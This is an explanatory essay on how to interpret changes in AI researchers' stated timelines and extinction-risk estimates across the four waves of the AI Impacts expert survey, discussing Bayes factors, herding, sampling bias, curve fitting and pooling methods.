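# Shifts in Surveys of AI Timelines and Risk as Evidence, and Herding Among Forecasters

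## What a change in stated probabilities can tell you

Surveys of AI timelines ask people how likely artificial intelligence is to reach a given level of ability by a given date. The level is usually demanding, such as machines that can do everything human workers do. The people who run the surveys often summarize the answers as the year by which the group thinks AI is 50% likely to have reached that level. Many of these surveys also ask for a risk estimate, the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Over the past few years the dates have moved earlier, and some of the risk estimates have risen.

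The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts sends to people who have recently published in leading AI venues, recorded one large shift. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the summer of 2022, respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060, but by October 2023 the 50% date had moved to 2047. If you are not an AI researcher, how much should this thirteen-year shift change your own forecast?

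### Where a shift can come from

What a change in stated probabilities can tell you depends on what caused it, and there are at least six possible causes. The simplest is that different people answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they had 738 respondents from two conferences in 2022 and 2,778 from six venues in 2023. They compared the new venues with the old ones and found similar opinions, so this explanation looks weaker for ESPAI than it would from the respondent and venue counts alone.

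A second possible explanation is the wording of the question, or the statistics used to combine many answers into one date. ESPAI asks half its respondents for the year by which HLMI reaches a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away for respondents who named years and 34 years away for those who named probabilities. Both surveys mixed the two wordings, so this can hardly explain the thirteen-year shift between them. Still, the gap between the wordings is larger than that shift.

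Respondents may also have learned something between the two surveys, either from public evidence, such as OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which everybody in the field saw, or from private evidence, as when a researcher tries a model that nobody outside the company has used or watches her own project go much better than planned. Social influence may also have changed some answers. Two widely signed open letters about AI safety appeared in the same period, and a respondent may have changed her estimate because colleagues had changed theirs, without having looked at any new result.

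The last possible cause is noise. Most people have no settled probability for what machines will do in the 2050s, so the number they give may vary from one day to the next. A survey also draws a sample, and samples vary. Grace and colleagues tested the change among the respondents who named years and got p = .0001, which makes sampling variation a poor explanation. But a significance test can't show which of the remaining causes was at work, and this matters because private evidence could be a reason to revise your view of AI a lot, while a change in who answered is no reason to revise it.

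### Odds and the Bayes factor

To say how much, it helps to switch from probabilities to odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 (one to four) and 40% to odds of 0.67 (two to three). Evidence acts on odds by multiplication:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

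Suppose an expert gives a 20% probability that HLMI will exist by 2045, then studies a new result and raises it to 40%. The result multiplied her odds by 2.67, from 0.25 to 0.67. The same factor would take someone who started at 5% to about 12%, and someone who started at 60% to 80%. The factor describes the evidence, but the change in percentage points also depends on the person's starting probability.

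Suppose you are at 20% too. If you trust the expert and have not seen the result, you should also move to 40%, because her new estimate reflects evidence you lack. If you read the same result last week and your 20% already takes it into account, her change gives you little new information, so you should hardly move.

A second expert then also moves from 20% to 40%. If he found separate evidence of his own, the factor applies twice, and 0.25 × 2.67 × 2.67 gives odds of 1.78, or 64%. You end up more confident than either expert because each has half of the evidence and you now have both halves. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) call this "synergy" and argue that a good rule for learning from peers should allow it. If both experts had read the same paper, the right answer would still be 40%, because moving to 64% would count the same evidence twice.

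Most real cases fall in between. Suppose each expert's factor of 2.67 combines a factor of 2 from a model release they both saw and a factor of 1.33 from something only that expert knew. Counting the release and each private piece of evidence once gives 2 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 3.56, which raises your probability to 47%.

Philosophers who study how to combine opinions draw the same distinction more formally. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three ways of merging several people's probabilities into one. They argue that plain averaging can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth. Geometric and multiplicative pooling can both be justified as ways of getting at the truth, geometric when people rely on shared information and multiplicative when they rely on private information. Geometric pooling leaves a unanimous 40% at 40%,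 while multiplicative pooling lets matching opinions reinforce each other. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, examine a multiplicative rule for when you hear an opinion without the evidence behind it. For opinions about objective chances, the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours, which is appropriate only if that evidence is new to you.

The distinction matters for an argument that policy analysts already make from the surveys. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. They treat these as independent methods and conclude that the consistency strengthens the signal. The consistency does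 rule out a quirk of ESPAI's wording as the cause, since that would not be expected to move a prediction market. But the evidence behind the methods is not independent, because the researchers, traders and modellers all watched the same systems come out and can read one another's forecasts. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate discoveries would be, though it is hard to say how much weaker.

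An expert's change in probabilities can be informative even if you have seen the same evidence, because she may be better at interpreting it. Suppose you tried ChatGPT and thought it a clever toy, while someone who has trained such systems for ten years tried it and doubled her odds on HLMI. You should probably move some of the way toward her view. A second expert who draws the same conclusion from the same system is also of some use, as a check on whether the first misread it. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so skill at interpreting evidence must be worth something. It is less clear whether AI researchers have this skill. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research and may lack general forecasting ability.

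### Predictable and unpredictable updates

Probability theory also restricts how one person's view can change over time. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side of the equation is your probability today, and the right side is the average of the two probabilities you might hold tomorrow, each weighted by how likely you think you are to end up holding it. Yudkowsky named this rule in the title of *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. It is also called the martingale property, because mathematicians call a quantity a martingale when its expected future value equals its present value. If you expect next year's news to make you more confident in H on average, you should be more confident already.

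People often shorten this to "if you can predict which way you will update, update now". The slogan is a sound warning against putting off a conclusion that you can see coming, but it is literally false, because the rule fixes the average of your future views and not which direction is more likely. In an example from *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), you are 80% sure that a coming AI model will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50%; if it isn't, at 10%. Your probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, which is 42%. You have an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of coming down by 32, so the expected change is zero. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) concludes that a forecast's steady movement in one direction is a very unreliable sign of irrationality. To find out whether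 forecasters update too slowly, you need their record over many resolved questions, and nobody has such a record for the arrival of HLMI.

A run of surveys with ever earlier dates does not by itself show that the respondents made a mistake. The size of the changes can be more informative. Under the martingale property, you can never give more than a 50% chance to your probability later doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold. Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 1% today must therefore be at least 90% sure that she will never raise it to 10%. When hundreds of respondents do make a jump like that, they may all have been responding to the same large surprise, which counts as only one surprise however many people it affects and does not show that their earlier probabilities were unreasonable. Or their earlier probabilities may have left out developments they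 could already foresee.

Carlsmith suspects the second applies to many people, including himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he still became more worried when he used the new ones in 2023. He also describes revising an estimate without any news. In a report on AI risk, he had put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that anyone would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a probability of about 8% for catastrophe if such systems exist. When he imagined facing them, 8% seemed much too low, and he decided the 5% had been too low as well.

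If you had already thought this through, a correction of that sort gives you no reason to change your own estimate, though in survey results it looks exactly like a response to new evidence. The same two numbers also show how a risk estimate can rise without anyone learning more about how dangerous the systems are. If Carlsmith had merely become certain that the systems would arrive by 2070, his 5% would have had to rise to about 8%. Earlier timelines raise the risk before any fixed date, so when a survey shows both earlier timelines and higher risk, the two shifts may reflect a single piece of news.

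### How a date drifts when nothing happens

Forecast dates can move later even when forecasters are reasoning well. Suppose HLMI has a constant 3% chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived before. The median wait is then about 23 years. After each year without HLMI, the median wait is still about 23 years, so the median date moves one year later.

The drift is slower with a different spread of probabilities. Someone who in 2025 thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years has a median of 2045. If HLMI hasn't arrived by 2035, the remaining possibilities run from 2035 to 2065 and the median is 2050. The median gets later by only half a year per year because the chance of HLMI arriving in the coming year rises as the window closes.

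This is all consistent with the martingale property, which applies to the probability of a fixed claim. In 2023, the 3% forecaster gives a 52% probability to HLMI by 2047. If HLMI hasn't arrived ten years later, she gives 35%. But in 2023 she also saw a 26% chance that it would arrive within those ten years, which would have raised her probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 52%. Lewis points out that forecasters routinely, and rightly, lower their probabilities as time passes on questions of the form "will this happen by that date?"

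Without any news, the dates forecast in surveys should therefore move later over time. ESPAI's 2060 should have become about 2061 by the next survey, so the shift to 2047 is slightly more than thirteen years. The correction matters more over longer gaps. Between 2016 and 2022 the date barely moved, from 2061 to 2060, but the wait that respondents expected shrank by seven years.

The date alone cannot show whether a single shift of thirteen years is more than a reasonable person would make. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that when people report only their expectation of some quantity, any sequence of reports could come from a perfectly rational forecaster. A jump that would be astonishing in a quantity with a narrow range is routine in one with a huge range, so judging the jump requires knowing how uncertain the person was.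 Median dates have the same problem. Probabilities are easier to check because they must lie between 0 and 1, and the paper provides a statistical test for excessive movement in them.

### Level, change, and who listened to whom

A survey result contains both a level (respondents now say 2047) and a change (they used to say 2060), and it is easy to count the same information as both. If you had already taken the 2060 estimate into account, only the change is new. The level matters if you had never heard of ESPAI before, but updating further because the estimate moved alarmingly fast would count the latest evidence twice.

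The level of an expert's probability and the change in it also deserve different amounts of trust. Suppose your own probability is 5% and you are considering the expert who moved from 20% to 40%. If you trust her judgement about AI as a whole, you should move close to 40%. If you think people who choose a career in AI are enthusiasts who start too high, but that she reads new results competently, you should only multiply your odds by her factor of 2.67, which takes you to 12%. Comparing a group with its own past removes a constant bias of this kind, which is the best argument for paying attention to changes. But a group whose date moves by thirteen years in little over a year probably didn't hold its first date very firmly, and may not hold the second firmly either.

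Social influence is the hardest of the six causes to weigh as evidence. Herding means moving your stated view towards other people's, and people do it for good reasons as well as bad ones. Suppose ten forecasters are all at 20%. One of them spends months on the question and arrives at 40%, and the other nine adopt her number because they know she is careful. Each of the nine has very likely improved his own forecast. But someone who sees only the survey would see the same result if all ten had made separate discoveries. Moving from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds by 2.67, and ten independent updates of that size would justify a probability above 99.9%. The correct figure here is 40%, because only one forecaster contributed new information.

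Things are worse if some of the nine had evidence pointing the other way and kept quiet to avoid standing alone. Then the group's number is wrong, and the information that could have corrected it never reaches the survey. You cannot tell from the averages whether the nine imitated sensibly, imitated out of timidity, or all ten forecasters made separate discoveries. To tell these apart, you need to know whether the same people answered both times, what they had seen, and whose forecasts they had read.

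Evidence of this sort, of varying quality, exists for ESPAI's four waves and a later reanalysis of its answers, for a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, and for the public forecasting platform Metaculus. There are also experiments on herding in other fields, a tournament in which forecasters tried to persuade one another about existential risk, studies of AI forecasters who rely on each other's estimates, and researchers' public warnings from 2023 and 2026.

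## Four waves of the AI Impacts survey, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has kept nearly all the questions the same. Each wave goes to a new sample of researchers, so ESPAI alone can't show whether results shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered.

### Who answered

The 2016 and 2022 waves went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 AI Impacts contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, because another survey was using the other half, and 17% replied. In 2023 it contacted everyone it could find who had published the year before at any of five conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, or in one journal. Grace and colleagues found 20,066 email addresses for a list of about 21,800 names. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 15% of the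 people reached replied.

AI Impacts conducted the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it 21 months later, in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers therefore predate everything that happened in AI in 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

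With response rates this low, the results could be badly skewed if people with strong views on AI were more likely to answer, which is a real danger on this subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard answered a slightly altered ESPAI question. Before the event began, their average probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similar was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's 2023 respondents.

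AI Impacts tries to prevent this in two ways. Its invitation gives the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk, although it names some of the organisers and links to earlier surveys. It also offers payment to people who may have no interest in the topic. In 2023 it offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and AI Impacts then offered everybody $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. It also sent at least four reminders.

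Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so this imbalance probably makes ESPAI's dates a little too late.

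Demographic checks can't show whether people declined to take part because of their opinions. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives better evidence on this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them little or very little gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample. People committed to AI safety may well be overrepresented, but that can't explain why the median was as high as 5%.

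These checks mostly concern the level of the answers in 2023. A bias affects the change between waves only if it grew or shrank, and AI Impacts offers less evidence about that. The share of respondents who left before the end of the survey fell from 27% in 2022 to 5% in 2023, and the response rate fell by a third in 2024. Portfolio reports that the organisers also believe the survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. If company researchers expect HLMI sooner than university researchers do, their shrinking share of the sample would hide part of any shift towards earlier dates.

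### The dates

The table gives the year by which each wave's pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI and of full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL means that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
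| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The 2024 row comes from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues. AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from the 2022 survey as 2059, and Portfolio still gives that date. Grace and colleagues give the FAOL date from the 2016 survey as 2136 in one place and 2138 in another. Neither difference matters for what follows.

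The FAOL column is much harder to believe than the HLMI column. The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023. It also rests on fewer answers, because AI Impacts gives most respondents the HLMI question instead. Only 97 people answered about FAOL in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet the two dates have never been less than 56 years apart. I would not update on a change in the FAOL date unless the HLMI date moved the same way.

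The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance has moved steadily earlier, by 14 years between 2016 and 2023. The year by which they gave it a 10% chance moved two years later over the same period, from 2025 in the first wave to 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third.

### Is the shift from 2022 to 2023 real?

Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to check whether sampling variation could explain the thirteen-year shift. The test discards the most extreme answers at both ends before comparing averages. Ordinary averages would be useless because some people answer "never", which the 2023 analysis records as 100 million years. After trimming, the expected wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. The wait for FAOL was 37.5 years shorter, with a wider interval of 13 to 62 years.

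In the 2023 wave, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had published only at the newly added venues gave 50% dates for HLMI within about three months of each other. Their dates for FAOL differed by 6.3 years. The respondents from the new venues made up 42% of the sample, so including them could account for at most about three years of the 48-year shift in the FAOL date.

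Even so, the 2022 NeurIPS and ICML authors may simply have been different people from the 2021 authors. A fast-growing field takes in many newcomers, and someone who enters AI in an exciting year may have shorter timelines than someone who entered ten years earlier. Asking the same people twice would rule this out, and that has been done once with ESPAI respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that included people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. Their pooled 50% date for HLMI moved later, from 2062 to 2076, but the change was not statistically significant.

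That result is weak evidence about 2016 to 2019 and no evidence about the year of ChatGPT. It agrees with the HLMI column, which changed little between 2016 and 2022. It also shows how noisy these dates are, since a pooled forecast from a small group can move by 14 years and still be consistent with no change of opinion. The 13-year shift is more credible because it comes from far more respondents. I think most of it reflects changed opinions among AI researchers, though I can't say how much came from new entrants.

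Portfolio gives no significance test for the further five-year shift between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Respondents came from the same six venues in both waves, which makes the results easier to compare, but the lower response rate and smaller share of company researchers in 2024 make this comparison less reliable than the previous one.

### Why did the distant dates move so much more?

ESPAI also asks when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry as well as a shop employee or composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. The 2022 and 2023 waves shared 32 of these tasks. On average, their 50% dates moved earlier by 1.0 year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved earlier by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48.

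This looks even stranger in a comparison with the 2016 wave, which had included 18 of the tasks. The dates for 15 of them had since moved later. If researchers had brought their HLMI forecasts forward because AI was progressing faster than they had expected, you would expect the task dates to have moved earlier too. It is hard to see what they could have learned that changed their view of the 2040s and 2050s so much and their view of the next ten years so little.

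Part of the answer is that years are a misleading unit. In 2022 the pooled forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between those points gives about 33% by 2047, the year by which the next wave's forecast reached 50%. Going from 33% to 50% doubles the odds, so the thirteen-year shift amounts to a Bayes factor of about 2. If a nearer task's probability climbs by 5 percentage points a year around the middle of the forecast, moving its date one year earlier raises the probability for the original year from 50% to 55%, a Bayes factor of about 1.2. The evidence about HLMI still looks stronger, but far less than thirteen times as strong.

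You can see something similar by comparing waiting times. About fourteen months passed between the two surveys, so a task whose date moved one year earlier was about 2.2 years closer. If the task was eight years away in 2023, the expected wait had shrunk by 22%. The wait for HLMI had shrunk by 37% and the wait for FAOL by 35%. These declines look more like a single change in respondents' views, perhaps that AI progress would be faster in general.

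A general speed-up doesn't fit the results perfectly. If researchers had concluded that everything would go one and a half times as fast, all the waits should have shrunk by a third. A task eight years away in 2023 would have been 12 years away in 2022, so its date would have moved almost three years earlier rather than one. A general speed-up also doesn't explain why the dates of 11 tasks moved later.

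The list of tasks may explain some of this. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 in the survey, whether or not it thought AI had already done it. Someone asked when AI will win a poker tournament may assume it hasn't yet and name a year in the near future. If next year's respondents reason the same way, the date moves a year later without anyone becoming more pessimistic. I doubt this explains all 15 tasks whose dates moved later after 2016. Some 2016 respondents were probably too optimistic about the near term.

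Another possibility is that researchers learned something about obstacles to general AI that never applied to the narrower tasks. Suppose you think either that current methods are enough and HLMI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, or that HLMI needs some missing idea and is equally likely to arrive at any time between 40 and 140 years from now. If you give the first possibility 40%, your 50% date is 57 years away. If you then use a language model that can write code, explain jokes and translate, and raise the first possibility to 60%, your 50% date becomes 33 years away.

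A Bayes factor of only 2.25 produced that 24-year jump. Your 10% date has moved much less, from 10 years away to about 7, and your forecast for laundry-folding need not have moved at all. This is roughly the pattern in ESPAI, where the 10% date for HLMI moved by just two years between 2022 and 2023.

ESPAI's questions about single occupations partly test the idea of a general obstacle. Among respondents who named years, the expected wait until AI can replace AI researchers fell by 22 years between the two waves. It fell by about 6 years for surgeons and 3.5 for retail salespeople, and did not fall for truck drivers. This supports the idea, because AI research probably depends more on general ability than truck driving does. The answers about mathematics are evidence against it. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to prove publishable new theorems about 20 years after it writes a bestselling novel,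 so they evidently saw a serious obstacle there, but the expected wait for theorems hadn't changed. The estimate of no change is very imprecise, with an interval from about 7 years longer to 7 years shorter.

A less flattering reading is that respondents had little basis for their distant dates. People who work on robots can say something sensible about when a robot will fold laundry, but almost nobody can say much about the 2050s. A year of startling products and worried headlines could therefore move the distant dates a long way even if respondents learned nothing about them. The way the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved makes this easy to believe.

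But if the mood of 2023 was enough to shift the HLMI date, it should have shifted other vague answers too, and several of them stayed the same. In both 2022 and 2023, the median ESPAI respondent saw an "about even chance" that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents also became less inclined to expect extreme results from HLMI, whether very good or very bad, although general excitement or alarm should have made them more inclined to.

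Researchers don't seem to have learned the news from their own work either. AI Impacts asks them whether their area progressed faster in the first or second half of their time in it. The share choosing the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. If many researchers had seen progress speed up sharply in their own areas, that share should have risen more between 2022 and 2023.

I think the idea of a general obstacle explains the pattern best, though the units and the old tasks explain part of it. If so, many respondents revised their dates after seeing the same few language models, which you have probably seen too. Their shift would then mainly be evidence about how people who know the field interpret those models.

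### The rise in the median risk estimate

The median risk estimate rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts asks about catastrophe in several ways, so judging how much changed requires knowing exactly what it asked.

The survey asks all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five possible results, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also gets one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause this, and the second asks for the probability that it will happen because humans cannot control advanced AI. The third, which AI Impacts added in 2023, limits the general version to the next 100 years.

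The figures of 5% and 10% both come from the general version, so AI Impacts has not simply switched questions. Here is what else is known about the two waves:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general version | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general version | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share answering at least 10%, all three versions | about 47% | 51% |

Portfolio reports the figures for 2024. The 2023 mean comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The 47% is an average of the shares that Grace and colleagues give for the three versions, weighted by the number of respondents to each.

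The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. In terms of odds, the change in the median looks like a Bayes factor of 2.1 and the change in the mean like a factor of 1.16. They differ so much because people tend to estimate the risk of extinction in round numbers, and few write 7%. If nearly everyone near the middle says either 5% or 10%, the median has to be one or the other. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general version answered 10% or more, so the median was 5%. It rose to 10% once a few more people in every hundred had chosen 10%.

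That small movement is probably not due to chance. With samples of this size, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the observed difference is four or five points. But the new median is sensitive to nonresponse. Of the 1,580 respondents in 2024, 1,489 answered one of the three direct questions. If the other 91 had all answered below 10%, the share at 10% or more would be 48%, and the median across the three versions would drop below 10% again. AI Impacts tested the 2023 median against a similar worst case, and it stayed at 5%.

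A change of wording can have the same effect on the answers as the year between the waves. AI Impacts notes that the version about losing control had a median of 10% in both 2022 and 2023. That is higher than the median for the general version, which is illogical because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Naming a cause apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine. The share of respondents in 2023 who gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance also varied with the question, from 38% to 51%. Comparing the general version from one wave with the control version from the next would show a "rise" even if no opinions had changed.

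The question's format matters even more. When respondents in 2023 divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" 9% on average. When AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, the average for the general version of the question was 16.2%. The two questions are not identical, but the gap between their averages is more than three times as large as the rise in the mean from 2023 to 2024.

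A median can also hide a change. On the five-result question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was steady until 2023 and then doubled, while the rest of the answers suggest that researchers' concern fell quite a lot and then rose a little. I wouldn't rely too heavily on the fall, though, because so many people abandoned the 2022 survey before the end.

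A change in who answered might account for some of the later rise. In 2023, the median answer to the direct questions was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought about it little. By the end of 2024, AI risk was more familiar, and a smaller fraction of AI Impacts' invitees took part. A sample with a few more people who had thought a lot about it would produce a higher median even if nobody had changed their mind.

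Earlier timelines don't automatically raise this estimate, because the general version of the question specifies no date. The two kinds of estimate also haven't moved together. ESPAI's timelines shifted most between 2022 and 2023, when the average probability of an extremely bad result fell.

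## One set of answers, several headline dates

AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date for HLMI from the answers of 1,714 people. It fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and kept the question about tasks separate from the question about occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, made different choices in these steps and got 2073 from the same 2023 answers. Although nobody's opinion had changed, the two dates differ by 26 years, twice the shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves.

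### What respondents write down

For each milestone, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, ESPAI supplies 10%, 50% and 90%, and the respondent says how many years it will take for the milestone to become that likely. In the fixed-years format, ESPAI supplies the years and the respondent supplies the probabilities. Everyone keeps one format for the whole survey. These are the raw answers from 2023, before any processing:

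| | HLMI: median | HLMI: middle 70% | FAOL: median | FAOL: middle 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 2 to 20 | 40 | 10 to 100 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 7 to 50 | 70 | 20 to 200 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 15 to 100 | 100 | 35 to 500 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% | 0% | 0% to 10% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% | 2% | 0% to 30% |
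| Probability within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% to 95% | 10% | 0% to 60% |

The median answer puts a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away in one format and 40 years away in the other. The differences between people are even larger.

### Fitting a curve to three points

AI Impacts represents each respondent with a full curve that the respondent never sees. It needs these curves to merge the two formats, because a list of years cannot be averaged with a list of probabilities. It also needs them to compare waves in the fixed-years format, since "within 20 years" means a different calendar year in each wave.

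AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches in time. Adjusting them is generally enough to make the curve pass through two points, and those two points then determine where the third falls on the curve.

A gamma curve sometimes fits all three of a person's answers well. The median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, and a gamma curve that fits the first two reaches 90% at about 53 years. But suppose you think HLMI is 10% likely within 20 years, 50% likely within 30, and 90% likely only within 150, because you expect a very long wait if the current approach fails. A gamma curve that fits your first two answers reaches 90% after about 43 years, which leaves out that long wait.

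A loss function decides which compromise counts as the best fit. If p is the probability a respondent gave at some point and q is the curve's probability there, AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared error:

squared error = Σ (p − q)²

Adamczewski argues for log loss instead:

log loss = −Σ [p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The difference between squared error and log loss shows up near 0% and 100%. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted gamma curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski calculates that this multiplied the respondent's odds by 777. Under squared error, the miss is about as bad as turning a 50% into a 60%. Under log loss, it is roughly 26 times as bad as that, so a fit that minimises log loss avoids it.

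When a gamma curve couldn't fit all three answers, minimizing squared error tended to match two well and the third terribly. The badly matched answer was always the 10% or the 90% point, never the 50%. Adamczewski judges the typical fit acceptable but more than 15% of the fits extremely poor.

The pooled forecast, though, barely changed when Adamczewski tried log loss, several other families of curve, and a "flexible" kind he developed himself that passes through all three points. He says he doesn't fully understand why. Part of the reason may be that the bad fits don't move the 50% point. Squared error also keeps each miss small in percentage points, and AI Impacts then averages percentage points. His flexible curves are proprietary, but they make so little difference that readers can accept his other results without trusting them.

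The FAOL date deserves more suspicion, because half the respondents to that question never gave a date for a 50% chance. The fixed-years format stops at 50 years, where the median answer was 10%. For someone who gives the three median answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, a gamma curve puts the 50% point about 158 years away. A lognormal curve, which has a longer tail and fits the same answers about equally well, puts it about 229 years away. Such differences may largely cancel out when the answers are pooled, as they did for the families of curves Adamczewski tried, but a 50% date in the 22nd century still comes partly from curve-fitting rather than from anyone's opinion.

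### Four ways to pool

Once everyone has a curve, you can either pick a year and combine the probabilities people give for it, or pick a probability and combine the years when their curves reach it.

AI Impacts picks a year and takes the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which is called the linear pool. You could instead use the median probability or the geometric mean of odds. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, you turn each of the n probabilities into odds, multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and turn the result back into a probability. For a single yes-or-no claim, this is the same as the geometric pooling that Dietrich and List defend for people who have the same information.

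Adamczewski uses two small examples to show how differently these methods treat extreme views. One pair of forecasters gives probabilities of 1% and 10%, and another gives 0.1% and 10%.

| | 1% and 10% | 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 1.0% |

A forecaster who says 0.1% is claiming odds about ten times as long as one who says 1%. Changing an answer from 1% to 0.1% barely affects the arithmetic mean, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds by about two thirds. Which mean is better depends on whether you think the forecaster has grounds for saying 0.1%. If people who give extreme answers are mostly overconfident, it may be wise to give their answers little weight.

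The geometric mean of odds doesn't work in ESPAI. It multiplies respondents' odds together, and a probability of 0% has odds of zero, so a single respondent at 0% would fix the pooled forecast at 0% whatever the other 1,713 thought. A single 100% would fix it at 100%, and if both occur the result is undefined. Many respondents do write 0% or 100%, and many more have fitted curves so close to one of these that a computer rounds them to exactly 0% or 100%. The rounding is also uneven, because computers store tiny numbers much more precisely than numbers just below 1. A probability of one in a billion billion is stored as a small number, but a probability that far below 100% is rounded to 100%.

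One possible fix is to winsorize the answers, replacing everything below some floor with the floor and everything above some ceiling with the ceiling. But the result depends heavily on the floor, and there is no good way to choose between 1% and 0.1%. Adamczewski therefore rejects winsorizing for the headline figure but uses it to examine the arithmetic mean. The ESPAI averages are roughly what the geometric mean of odds gives with a floor of 10% and a ceiling of 90%. Averaging probabilities is therefore a bit like recording a 1% answer as 10%, which is odd when the survey itself asks about 10% and 90% as if they were ordinary levels of confidence.

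This problem doesn't arise when forecasters avoid 0% and 100%. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Atkinson fitted gamma curves to a smaller set of AGI forecasts and pooled them by the geometric mean of odds. He got a 50% date of 2043, and the whole curve was fairly close to the one from the original pooling method.

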